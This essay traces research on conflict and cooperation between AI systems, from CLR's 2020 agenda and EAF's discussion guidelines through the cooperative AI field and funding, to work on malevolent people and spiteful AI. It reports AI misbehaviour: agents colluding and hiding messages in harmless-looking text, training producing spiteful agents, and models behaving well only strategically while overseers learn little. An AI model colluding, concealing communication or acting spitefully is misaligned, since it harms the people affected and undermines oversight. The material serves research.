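### The agenda's questions

Much of the agenda concerns which kinds of commitment help. In the part on governance, Clifton observes that courts enforce contracts but do not let a blackmailer commit to a threat by arranging to be jailed for failing to carry it out. That selective approach might be a model for AI. Another possible model is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other monitor their military activities from the air. Clifton also proposes case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and protection rackets,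 and of whether formal research has ever changed critical decisions. The Cold War is a worrying precedent, since some critics think simple models of rational behaviour did more harm than good during that period.

The part on credibility starts from a program that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The program reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But two programs that behave identically and differ by a single character would defect against each other. A player's actions may also differ from the code it shows. If two robots move by pressing buttons, each might show the other a cooperative program and then press the wrong button. Clifton suggests that cryptographic proofs could help close this gap. In some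 ways AI systems may find it harder than people to be believed, because they lack involuntary signals such as visible anger.

The part on bargaining includes surrogate goals and a more careful kind of commitment. A driver in a game of Chicken could commit to crash only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize, instead of threatening to crash unless the other swerves. In Clifton's version of the game, drivers who choose at random get −0.1 each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But many splits meet this condition, and two drivers who insist on different ones still crash.

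People may control the AI systems or train them by example, so the agenda also covers human behaviour. In laboratory experiments, people often reach different bargains from those theorists recommend. In one war game that Clifton cites, players went to war much more often when nobody could enforce their commitments. Nobody knew whether people would believe an AI system's threats, or how quickly people would use a commitment device if they had one.

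### Learning tit-for-tat

The part on machine learning led to the first technical result. Clifton sketches a plan for two AI agents that will interact many times. They agree on a welfare function, a formula that combines both payoffs into one score, and each acts to maximise that score. If one detects that the other has deviated, it switches to a punishment.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose the agents can choose among three joint plans. The table shows how much each agent would gain from each plan compared with having no agreement.

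| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

A utilitarian formula selects plan A, which has the largest sum of gains. The Nash formula selects B, which has the largest product, and an egalitarian formula selects C, where the agent that gains less does best. All three are respectable standards of fairness, and each agent will favour the one that suits it.

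Punishment has its own difficulties. With Carla and Dov's payoffs from the previous section, cheating once yields 3 instead of 2. If the other side then defects for one round, the cheat gets 0 instead of 2. On average, cheating loses more than it gains if the chance of detection is above one half. A harsher policy of hurting the cheat as much as possible forever would deter cheating even if detection were rare. Clifton calls this policy extremely dangerous because a single mistake would start the punishment, and prefers something closer to tit-for-tat, which stops punishing once the other side cooperates. Even tit-for-tat can start a feud if a party punished by mistake thinks the other side is cheating and retaliates.

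In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as a paper draft from 2020, Clifton and Maxime Riché developed the plan for agents that are still learning. A learning agent keeps changing its behaviour, so the other has no fixed policy to check. Under learning tit-for-tat, the two agents instead agree to learn by adjusting their behaviour to raise the shared welfare score. Neither can see everything the other does, so each infers from what it observes whether the other is learning in the agreed way, and punishes it if not. In tests on two social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, agents using this method cooperated with each other, punished selfish learners, and resisted exploitation by them.

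Agents of the same design can cooperate more easily because they have the same welfare function and the same test for cheating. If one designer chooses the Nash welfare function and another the egalitarian one, each agent may treat the other as a cheat. Clifton wrote about this problem of choosing between equilibria later in 2020. In its review of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk concluded that AI developers might reduce the risk by coordinating on some features of their systems. Competing companies would then have to solve part of the problem through negotiation rather than engineering.

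A footnote in the same review describes one of the clearest cases of outside influence from this period. Conversations at one of the group's 2019 workshops inspired Adrian Hutter of Google Zurich to write a paper on learning between agents that can read each other's code. The group also presented its work in 2020 at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several university institutes. Those talks show that the group had access to people who could use its ideas, but not what those people thought of them.

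### A new name

On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and its parent foundation stopped using its own brand. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name sounded grandiose for such a small group and that British law protects the word "institute". Staff and supporters had suggested more than 600 ideas for a new name.

The group left "suffering" out of its new name and put it in the tagline and mission statement because, in its experience, academics took the word to mean direct charity or activism. The new name made it easier to approach researchers who had no interest in the group's ethics. It is also less informative, since many long-term risks have little to do with suffering.

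### Rules for writing about a bad future

The foundation had already changed how it wrote about the future. In 2019 it worked on two sets of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy. One was for people focused on suffering, and the other was for people working on existential risk and longtermists, who give priority to the long-term future.

The first set of guidelines is *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, by Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019). They worried that a reader might try to cause human extinction after combining three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should do whatever seems best even if nearly everyone objects, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) already argued against the second belief and did not want to discourage the third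 in general, because effective altruism depends on it, so the first was the one left to address.

The guidelines make four recommendations:

- Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, not about how bad the future could be, so that no reader comes away contemplating extinction.
- Present opposing views fairly, going beyond what academic norms require.
- Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
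- Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and use them only where the argument needs them.

They apply to "all forms of public communication", including scholarly publications. They also suggest circulating riskier material privately among researchers.

The companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), asks writers on those subjects to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering. It also asks them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways to prevent astronomical harm where the audience is receptive.

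Beckstead's guidelines list their endorsers: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. They endorsed the request to longtermists, not the restrictions the foundation placed on its own side. The foundation's document mentions feedback from several organisations but names no endorsers.

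Safety was part of the case for the guidelines. The foundation knew of no violence by anyone in its community, but even one attack could have been catastrophic for the victims and the cause. The guidelines were also meant to bring practical benefits, including research retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors. Under both documents, writers should choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation. The bargain also led to better representation of s-risks, and the foundation cited 80,000 Hours' job board and edits to an article on the long-term future as examples.

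Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, objects that private guidelines, written with a funder's employee, discouraged a legitimate philosophical position (Knutsson 2019). His paper *The World Destruction Argument* challenges moral views of the kind that Beckstead defends. By Knutsson's account, after a journal had accepted the paper, Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract. He also says the foundation indicated that following the guidelines would probably make future funding available. Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million in July 2019, the same month Torges showed Knutsson the guidelines. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. When Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant depended on the guidelines, Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its grant page, and Torges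 declined to answer.

The foundation's plans confirm part of this. It wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in the same sentence. Knutsson also gathered from a conversation with a manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. This is good evidence that the foundation connected the guidelines to the grant, but not that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on them.

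A reader raised a different objection in the comments on *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*. The reader argued that people who expect a good future should worry about astronomical suffering anyway, so mentioning it is a small concession, but people focused on suffering had to supply arguments against their own values. The foundation replied that the requests in both documents were similar and that balanced arguments persuade more people. After more discussion, the reader still saw a difference but thought the deal might be fair.

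The worry about violence is a good reason to be careful with writing that makes extinction sound desirable, but a weaker reason to avoid asking whether the future will be bad overall. Althaus and Gloor's case for working on s-risks depends partly on that question, and readers can't judge the case if its supporters avoid the question.

The foundation published both documents in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and should have asked for feedback more systematically. It promised to reassess them at the end of 2020, but CLR postponed this by a few months.

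### Would capable AI systems avoid conflict anyway?

Better relations with the community did not give alignment researchers a reason to work on conflict. If war leaves both sides worse off than some deal, a sufficiently capable AI should find the deal, and an aligned AI should try to reach it. On this view, researchers should solve alignment and leave negotiation to the AI systems. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, named the claim about capability the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

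*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out what must be true for the objection to fail. Technical work on conflict helps only if at least one condition in each row of this table holds.

| Question | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Why would AI systems fight? | They don't regard the conflict as costly | They can fight but aren't capable enough to avoid it |
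| Why isn't alignment work enough? | Aligned systems might still fight | Researchers can make even misaligned systems less prone to conflict |

If neither condition in the first row holds, AI systems will avoid conflict without intervention. If neither condition in the second row holds, alignment is both necessary and sufficient for preventing conflict, so work on conflict adds nothing.

The first row depends on what "costly" means. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. AI systems that can prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements would avoid two kinds of costly war. The strong country could prove its strength, and the rising power could commit to the split. But Clifton and colleagues think that installing the technology for such proofs and commitments may be too risky early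 in a race between several AI systems, and that some of the necessary computations may be too hard for any system.

Other conflicts could remain even if each side could prove its claims and bind itself to its promises. In Chicken, two drivers who choose at random crash one time in a hundred, although neither has made a mistake. Some agents may also want conflict. In Powell's dispute, war is worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker, so any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both. If each side is spiteful and counts every point the other gets as a loss of half a point, that range shrinks to between about 57 and 63. If each counts it as a loss of a full point, no split is better for both than war.

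The second row is about what alignment can't do. Clifton and colleagues describe three ways in which aligned systems could fight a war that none of their overseers would endorse on reflection:

- The overseers lock in a design that cannot solve the problems of information and commitment.
- The systems unintentionally corrupt human preferences, so that people approve of things they would otherwise reject.
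- A catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood what they want.

Developers who can't give an AI the right goals might still be able to influence it early in training, at least by avoiding environments that reward spite. This could matter a great deal to people worried about s-risks, because a misaligned AI that isn't spiteful may be less likely to cause something worse than extinction. But developers would have to act before the AI understands its training well enough to behave as they want for reasons of its own. After that, they could learn little about its preferences from its good behaviour.

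The 2020 agenda had proposed research on conflict in six broad areas. In their reply, Clifton and colleagues tentatively pick out two directions as among the most promising: preventing aligned systems from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions, and finding out where a preference for conflict comes from. They concede that intent alignment may turn out to be both necessary and sufficient. They say the real disagreement is about quantities, such as how likely the various conflicts are and how much specific interventions would help, but they offer no estimates. They also admit that their posts have few concrete examples, and they leave aside the danger that AI systems that are better at cooperating could also collude against people.

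The remaining argument is mostly the familiar one that people and weaker AI systems may commit themselves before a capable, aligned AI has had time to think. This rebuts the claim that work on conflict must be redundant, but it doesn't show that a year of such work would achieve more than a year of work on alignment, especially for someone who doesn't give s-risks special weight. Clifton and colleagues themselves say the case for working on conflict seems stronger for people who do.

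Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo and Carl Shulman, all well known in AI safety, commented on a related draft, so prominent people outside the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) knew the argument. Public discussion was sparse. The index for *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers post, shows no comments on any of the three posts. CLR continued this work, with a research group on the causes of conflict in 2022, and still describes the 2020 agenda as influential on its priorities.

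## Cooperative AI becomes an academic field, 2020 to 2026

Few alignment researchers studied conflict between AI systems, but Allan Dafoe, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and seven researchers at DeepMind took up the closely related subject of cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a new field of research on how people and machines can "find ways to improve their joint welfare". The group wrote the paper for a workshop that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

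### The programme

AI's most famous successes were in games such as chess, Go and poker, in which one player wins what the other loses. Dafoe and colleagues thought researchers gave such games too much attention. Using keywords to sort papers, they estimated that 10 to 15 percent of machine learning's citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics. Yet pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common.

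The paper's four main topics are skills or arrangements that help people and machines cooperate. Traffic provides examples of all of them:

- **Understanding.** A self-driving car has to guess whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication.** The car should recognise a police officer's wave and be able to warn the cars behind it about debris.
- **Commitment.** A driver wants to cross several busy lanes. Another driver would make room, but only if sure that the first won't stay in the gap.
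- **Institutions.** Norms, laws or a congestion charge can give every driver a reason to behave in ways that help the rest.

The part on commitment overlaps most with Clifton's agenda. In Carla and Dov's Prisoner's Dilemma, each can give up 1 unit to give the other 3. Suppose Dov can now see what Carla has committed to. If she binds herself to help whatever he does, he should refuse to help, because he gets 3 instead of 2. If she binds herself to help only if he does, he gets 2 by helping and 0 by refusing, so he helps. Dafoe and colleagues think such conditional commitments are powerful but hard for one party to construct alone. In society they mostly seem to take the form of contracts, which need everyone's consent.

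Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish cooperative AI from alignment. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperation is mainly a "horizontal" problem, because several people's wishes count. This distinction is close to CLR's argument that two aligned systems with rival operators can still come into conflict.

### Skills that also serve coercion

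The same skills can also do harm. Sellers who cooperate can keep prices high, and pricing algorithms might learn to do this without communicating. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses. A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. They reason that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that large cooperative groups have historically done better than small predatory ones. Gains in coercive skill should mostly cancel out, just as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They concede that this argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. For destructive power, they appeal to deterrence, noting that nuclear weapons have made the leaders who hold them more careful with each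 other.

In Clifton's game of Chicken, the threat of a worse crash can make both drivers better off by deterring them from driving on. If each driver loses 10 in a crash, drivers who choose at random each drive on one time in ten and lose 0.1 on average. If each loses 1,000 in a crash, they drive on one time in a thousand and lose only 0.001 on average. But if mistakes also cause a crash one time in a thousand, whatever the drivers intend, those mistakes add an average loss per driver of 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Anyone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes therefore has reason to doubt that deterrence offsets the danger of greater destructive skills.

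Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Contracts are one candidate, because they require both sides to agree, and the victim of a threat is unlikely to do so. Clifton had made a similar point about courts, which enforce contracts but not blackmail.

### Who had the ideas first

Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019, five months before CLR published Clifton's agenda. Their paper cites another agenda from the AI safety community, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, but it doesn't cite Clifton's or thank him. Researchers from DeepMind had attended the Effective Altruism Foundation's workshop in May 2019, so the two groups may have discussed the subject before the first draft, though the paper contains no sign of it.

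A simpler explanation for the overlap is that both documents draw on Fearon and Powell's work on why rational parties fight. Other parts of the programme are older than either document. Computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s and built automated negotiators since the 1980s. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued for studying agents whose interests partly conflict. DeepMind's own researchers had published on learning agents in social dilemmas by 2017.

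The Cooperative AI Foundation, which now funds the field, credits Dafoe and his collaborators with starting it. Its *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* describes Graepel, one of the DeepMind authors, as a co-author of the "two influential papers that launched cooperative AI as a field", presumably the 2020 paper and a commentary in *Nature* the following May. CLR worked on conflict between AI systems early, but it didn't found cooperative AI.

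### A foundation and a laboratory

Dafoe wrote the *Nature* commentary with five others, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In a passage reprinted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they criticised AI research for its "methodological individualism", roughly, studying one agent at a time. They wrote that self-driving cars were learning to handle the road but were still novices at coordinating with other drivers. According to the University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson teaches, they called for more work on norms and social tools, and for closer links with the social and natural sciences. Rohin Shah summarised the piece for alignment researchers in the Alignment Newsletter.

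The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Swiss funder now called Macroscopic Ventures. Its five prospective trustees were Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Clifton, listed as affiliated with both CLR and the foundation, gave a talk in the foundation's seminar series in March 2022 and later became a trustee. Amodei and Donnelly are no longer on the board.

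That talk is one of the better signs of CLR's influence on the foundation. Clifton and Sammy Martin, also affiliated with CLR, spoke about "differential progress", meaning progress on skills that help cooperation without helping coercion as much. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists this among its principles and refers readers to a seminar on it, evidently Clifton and Martin's. Dafoe and colleagues had already asked which skills favour cooperation, so CLR helped to develop the principle but wasn't its only source.

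The Cooperative AI Foundation's first listed grant went to Conitzer for FOCAL, the new lab at Carnegie Mellon. The grant runs from 2021, although Conitzer was still at Duke University in January 2022. By December 2024 the foundation listed twelve grants totaling roughly $3 million.

| Recipient | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | $500,000 | Decision and game theory for cooperation between advanced AI systems |
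| Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether agents help or hinder each other |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Cooperation and negotiation by language models |
| Michigan | $347,424 | Ways to measure how cooperative AI agents are |
| Washington | $293,574 | How self-interested agents develop cooperative norms |
| Harvard | $233,264 | Aligning an AI system with a group of people |
| Bonn | €172,000 | When learning agents start to cooperate spontaneously |
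| Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that influence each other's learning |
| Harvard | $140,000 | Agents that commit first to get others to cooperate |
| MIT | $134,175 | A contest in cooperating with unfamiliar partners |
| Cornell | $123,682 | A definition of individual and shared intentions |
| University College London | £10,000 | Steering what other agents learn |

FOCAL's grant, about a sixth of the money, is the closest to CLR's concerns. The foundation says the lab aims to learn how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", which is almost Clifton's definition of the problem. The summary for Washington and Berkeley mentions defending against models that deceive or coerce, and the MIT contest tested bargaining and commitment among other skills. None of the twelve summaries mentions threats or suffering.

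The field is growing but still small. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 summer school in Toronto had 45 participants, and the foundation announced 14 new PhD fellows for its next cohort. According to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows in the latest round will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but no money for tuition or living costs.

### When fair agents disagree

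CLR's clearest technical contribution to the field is *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021), written with Dafoe, who had by then moved to DeepMind. The paper examines what happens when companies train their agents separately and give them different ideas of fairness. Three of the six authors worked at CLR. Julian Stastny had done part of the research as an intern there, and CLR had helped fund Johannes Treutlein, who was at the University of Toronto.

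In their simplest example, two agents each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

Clifton's agenda had described several formulas for a fair outcome, and here they conflict. The utilitarian formula selects Bach, because the payoffs add up to 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian formula selects Stravinsky, because the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash formula selects a coin toss, because the product of the agents' average payoffs, 3 and 1.5, is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

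Such disagreements arise only in some games. If Bach gave the agents payoffs of 3 and 2 and Stravinsky gave them 2 and 3, every impartial formula would select a fair coin toss between the two. Impartiality also rules out some greedy demands. If one outcome gave the agents 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, the second agent would prefer the second outcome, but no impartial formula would select it.

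The researchers trained agents in four games with two learning methods. Agents using the first, a version of tit-for-tat, learn to cooperate according to a chosen formula and to punish an opponent who deviates. Agents using the second take account of how their behaviour affects what their opponent learns. The researchers then paired agents that had been trained separately, as agents from rival companies would be.

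A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins each have one obvious way to cooperate, and the separately trained agents typically found it. The other two games were a repeated version of the concert problem and a coin game in which cooperation benefits one player more. In these two games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if both used the same formula, and much worse if their formulas differed. In the unequal coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished an opponent as a cheater when it was only following a different fair formula.

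The proposed remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable formulas. An agent picks again from its set if its opponent seems to be following a different formula, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the formulas. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no formula in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. Suppose each designer can build an agent that accepts either concert or one that insists on its owner's favourite. Two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time. These are the average payoffs, with the first agent's listed first, if we ignore the rounds they lose while settling.

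| | Second is flexible | Second insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. If the other's agent is flexible, each designer does best by insisting, but if both insist, neither gets anything. The remedy helps when designers don't know which formula others will use, but it doesn't stop a designer from exploiting an agent known to be flexible.

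The experiments were also far simpler than real negotiations. The agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and people wrote the agents' list of formulas by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss principles of fairness with each other instead. They motivate the research with trade, treaties and climate policy, and don't mention s-risks.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

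By 2025 language models could use software and act for their users, so encounters between AI agents no longer seemed far off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the risks of such encounters. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, which has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research charities.

The report describes three ways for a group of agents to fail:

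- **Miscoordination** happens when agents have the same goal but don't manage to cooperate, as when two people in a corridor step the same way.
- **Conflict** happens when agents with different goals don't cooperate, although they could all gain from it. It covers social dilemmas, military uses, and coercion and extortion.
- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate where they should compete, for instance by fixing prices, or by hiding messages to each other in harmless-looking text.

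It also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive each other or fail to reach a deal |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads to many others |
| Selection pressures | Competition or human training data produces harmful dispositions |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other get into feedback loops |
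| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they make threats or mistaken commitments |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents attack together, or a breach of one spreads to the rest |

Two of the seven risk factors are private information and commitment problems, which Clifton considered the most plausible causes of war between AI systems. Most of the others concern complex networks and computer security, which Clifton's agenda hardly covered. Like CLR, Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict between owners with different interests. Their introduction credits this point to Critch and Krueger, Dafoe and others, but not to Clifton.

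Clifton is the only author with a CLR affiliation, but was one of the six organisers, who are listed directly after the lead author. Caspar Oesterheld, by then at Carnegie Mellon, was a major contributor, and Conitzer was an adviser. The report's suggestions for research on conflict include ways to choose between competing ideas of fairness, which was the subject of CLR's paper with Dafoe. They also include evidential reasoning, on which evidential cooperation in large worlds depends. Evidential reasoning has few other advocates in AI, so Oesterheld or Conitzer may well have suggested it.

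### The 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Its partners are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that the company has spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that a new era is beginning.

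Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the money is for four kinds of work: building realistic test environments, studying how networks of agents behave, testing the systems that let agents identify and trust each other, and monitoring large populations of agents. Applications closed in early August. The partners planned to announce the awards in the autumn, but the foundation's website listed none as of early December.

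In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the partners name three papers as their inspiration:

- *Distributional AGI Safety*, from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that highly capable AI emerges from a network of specialised systems, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.
- *Scaling Trust*, from ARIA, proposes ways for agents to make secure contracts with each other at scale.
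- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the report by Hammond and colleagues.

CLR's connection to the call is indirect. The partners list thirteen earlier works on which the three papers build, going back to 1986. These include Clifton's agenda and FOCAL's agenda, by Conitzer and Oesterheld. The list is an acknowledgement from prominent funders, but it doesn't show that the call would have been different without either agenda.

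ARIA's proposal to let agents make contracts "without intermediaries" raises a problem that CLR had worried about. Courts are intermediaries, and they refuse to enforce blackmail. If agents could bind themselves without an intermediary, they might be able to commit to threats as easily as to promises. The partners don't discuss this danger in the call, although somebody testing the new systems could well study it.

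### Translation or dilution?

Clifton's agenda was about "avoiding conflict between transformative AI systems". The later documents keep much of its vocabulary but give it less prominence. For the 2025 report, the table covers the summary and the overview of risks and research directions.

| | CLR's agenda, January 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues, December 2020 | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Funding call, 2026 |
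|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The main subject | One reason to study cooperation | One of three failures | One risk among several |
| Commitment | A cause of war and a possible remedy | One of four main topics | One of seven risk factors | One feature of the systems to test |
| Coercion | Threats, ransomware and protection rackets | A possible side effect of cooperative skills | An example under two headings | Not mentioned |
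| Harm from executed threats | Surrogate goals might reduce it | Deterrence might prevent it | No separate entry | Not mentioned |
| Suffering | The reason for the agenda, given in its preface | Not among the downsides | Not mentioned as a risk | Not mentioned |

One can see this as a successful translation of CLR's concerns into terms that other researchers share. An AI system designed to avoid wars can do so whether its designers care about suffering, trade or traffic. CLR had started this shift itself when it mostly confined s-risks to the agenda's preface and chose a new name for itself that didn't mention suffering. As a result, researchers with no interest in CLR's ethics could work on the same problems, and some have. In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post on how to design AI competitions that don't reward spite, which CLR regards as a cause of conflict. In November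 it held a seminar on how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

One can also see the field's breadth as dilution. Traffic jams and wars are both failures of cooperation, but traffic jams are much easier to study. Researchers free to choose their topics may never get to the rare conflicts that could cause vast suffering. The published grants support this worry, since FOCAL is the only one of the twelve whose summary mentions catastrophe. Better cooperation in general might not help much with those conflicts either, because an agent that is excellent at scheduling meetings and sharing roads could still carry out a threat.

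For people who mainly want to reduce s-risks, the evidence so far fits dilution better, though the word is misleading because the field did not start out as CLR's. Dafoe's circle would probably have launched cooperative AI without Clifton's agenda. CLR's researchers then contributed to a programme that already included bargaining and the search for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. The 2026 awards will show whether the new partners also want to fund work on threats.

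## From malevolent people to malevolent models, 2020 to 2026

Three months after Clifton's agenda on conflict, Althaus and Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), which covered a topic the agenda had left out. They argue that people who enjoy cruelty or feel no guilt often rise to power, and that advanced AI could let one of them do permanent harm.

### Leaders with dark traits

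By a malevolent person they mean someone with a very high level of at least some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating others for one's own ends, with no regard for morality.
- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt.
- **Sadism:** taking pleasure in other people's pain.

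The four traits tend to occur together, and many people have a little of them.

The historical evidence mostly concerns dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the executions of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology and political instability may explain more than personality. But they argue that some people who gained power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used it relatively well, so the leader's character probably makes a difference. They say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase broad dangers, such as great power wars.

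Advanced AI could remove the limits on a malevolent leader's rule. Stalin's rule ended with his death, but a dictator with an obedient AI and a digital copy of his mind might rule forever. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because the AI would be doing what its operator wanted. Malevolent people may also skip safety precautions when they build AI, and they seem more willing than others to make threats.

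Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is a test for malevolence that is hard to cheat. Questionnaires fail because a clever psychopath can lie. Clinical diagnoses miss the most dangerous people, who control their impulses well enough to stay out of prison and therapy. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former associates, or using brain scans to look for signs of pleasure at the sight of others' pain. But researchers would need known cases to develop such a scan, and most known cases are people who got caught. A government could also use a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

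Even an honestly administered test would make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test detects 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 59 people, about 50 of them wrongly. Being flagged might justify a closer background check, but not a ban from office.

Other proposals include supporting democracy, reducing political instability, and screening the people whose feedback trains powerful AI systems. The most controversial is that parents should avoid the most extreme dark traits if they ever select embryos for personality. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they warn that a regime could use the same methods to breed obedience.

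The essay gave other effective altruists a new topic. The 80,000 Hours profile *Risks from malevolent actors* builds on it and rates the problem "sometimes recommended", below the charity's top priorities. *What is malevolence?*, a later post, continues the work on measurement and points out that people with dark traits can also have moral convictions. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus has since extended the concern to fanatics, who might use AI to make the world fit their beliefs rather than give up those beliefs.

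Researchers have also begun to study how a small group could use AI to seize power. This work overlaps with the essay's scenario of a permanent dictator, but that is weak evidence that the essay influenced it. Someone who wants to stop a coup needs to know how it could happen but doesn't need to know whether its leader is a sadist, so researchers could easily have reached the subject without reading about the Dark Tetrad.

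### Why a spiteful AI would be dangerous

Althaus and Baumann briefly raised the possibility that AI systems might become malevolent. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they helped some people in some circumstances, so training could produce similar traits in an AI if such behaviour earned rewards. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton developed this idea in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). They define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

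Spite would make Alice's threat to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob more credible. If she cares only about money and he refuses to give in, she has a reason to back down. But if she values each dollar of the $1,000 of damage to him at 20 cents, the advertisements are worth $200 to her and she comes out $100 ahead. She then doesn't need a commitment or a reputation to make the threat credible. A surrogate goal would also protect Bob less well, because burning her own money would not give Alice the same satisfaction.

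Spite also makes war more attractive, as in Powell's territorial dispute. A spiteful AI might cause suffering even without a conflict, because it wants to.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

- **It works as a commitment.** In Chicken, other drivers will swerve for someone they believe would enjoy a crash. Training could therefore favour agents that really are like that.
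- **It raises the agent's rank.** Suppose an agent can share a resource, so that it and its rival score 5 each, or sabotage the rival, so that it scores 4 and the rival 1. Developers who keep the agents with the highest scores will favour sharing. Developers who keep whichever agent beats its rival will favour sabotage.
- **Humans teach it.** People often take revenge even when it does them no good, and an AI that imitates them may learn to do the same.
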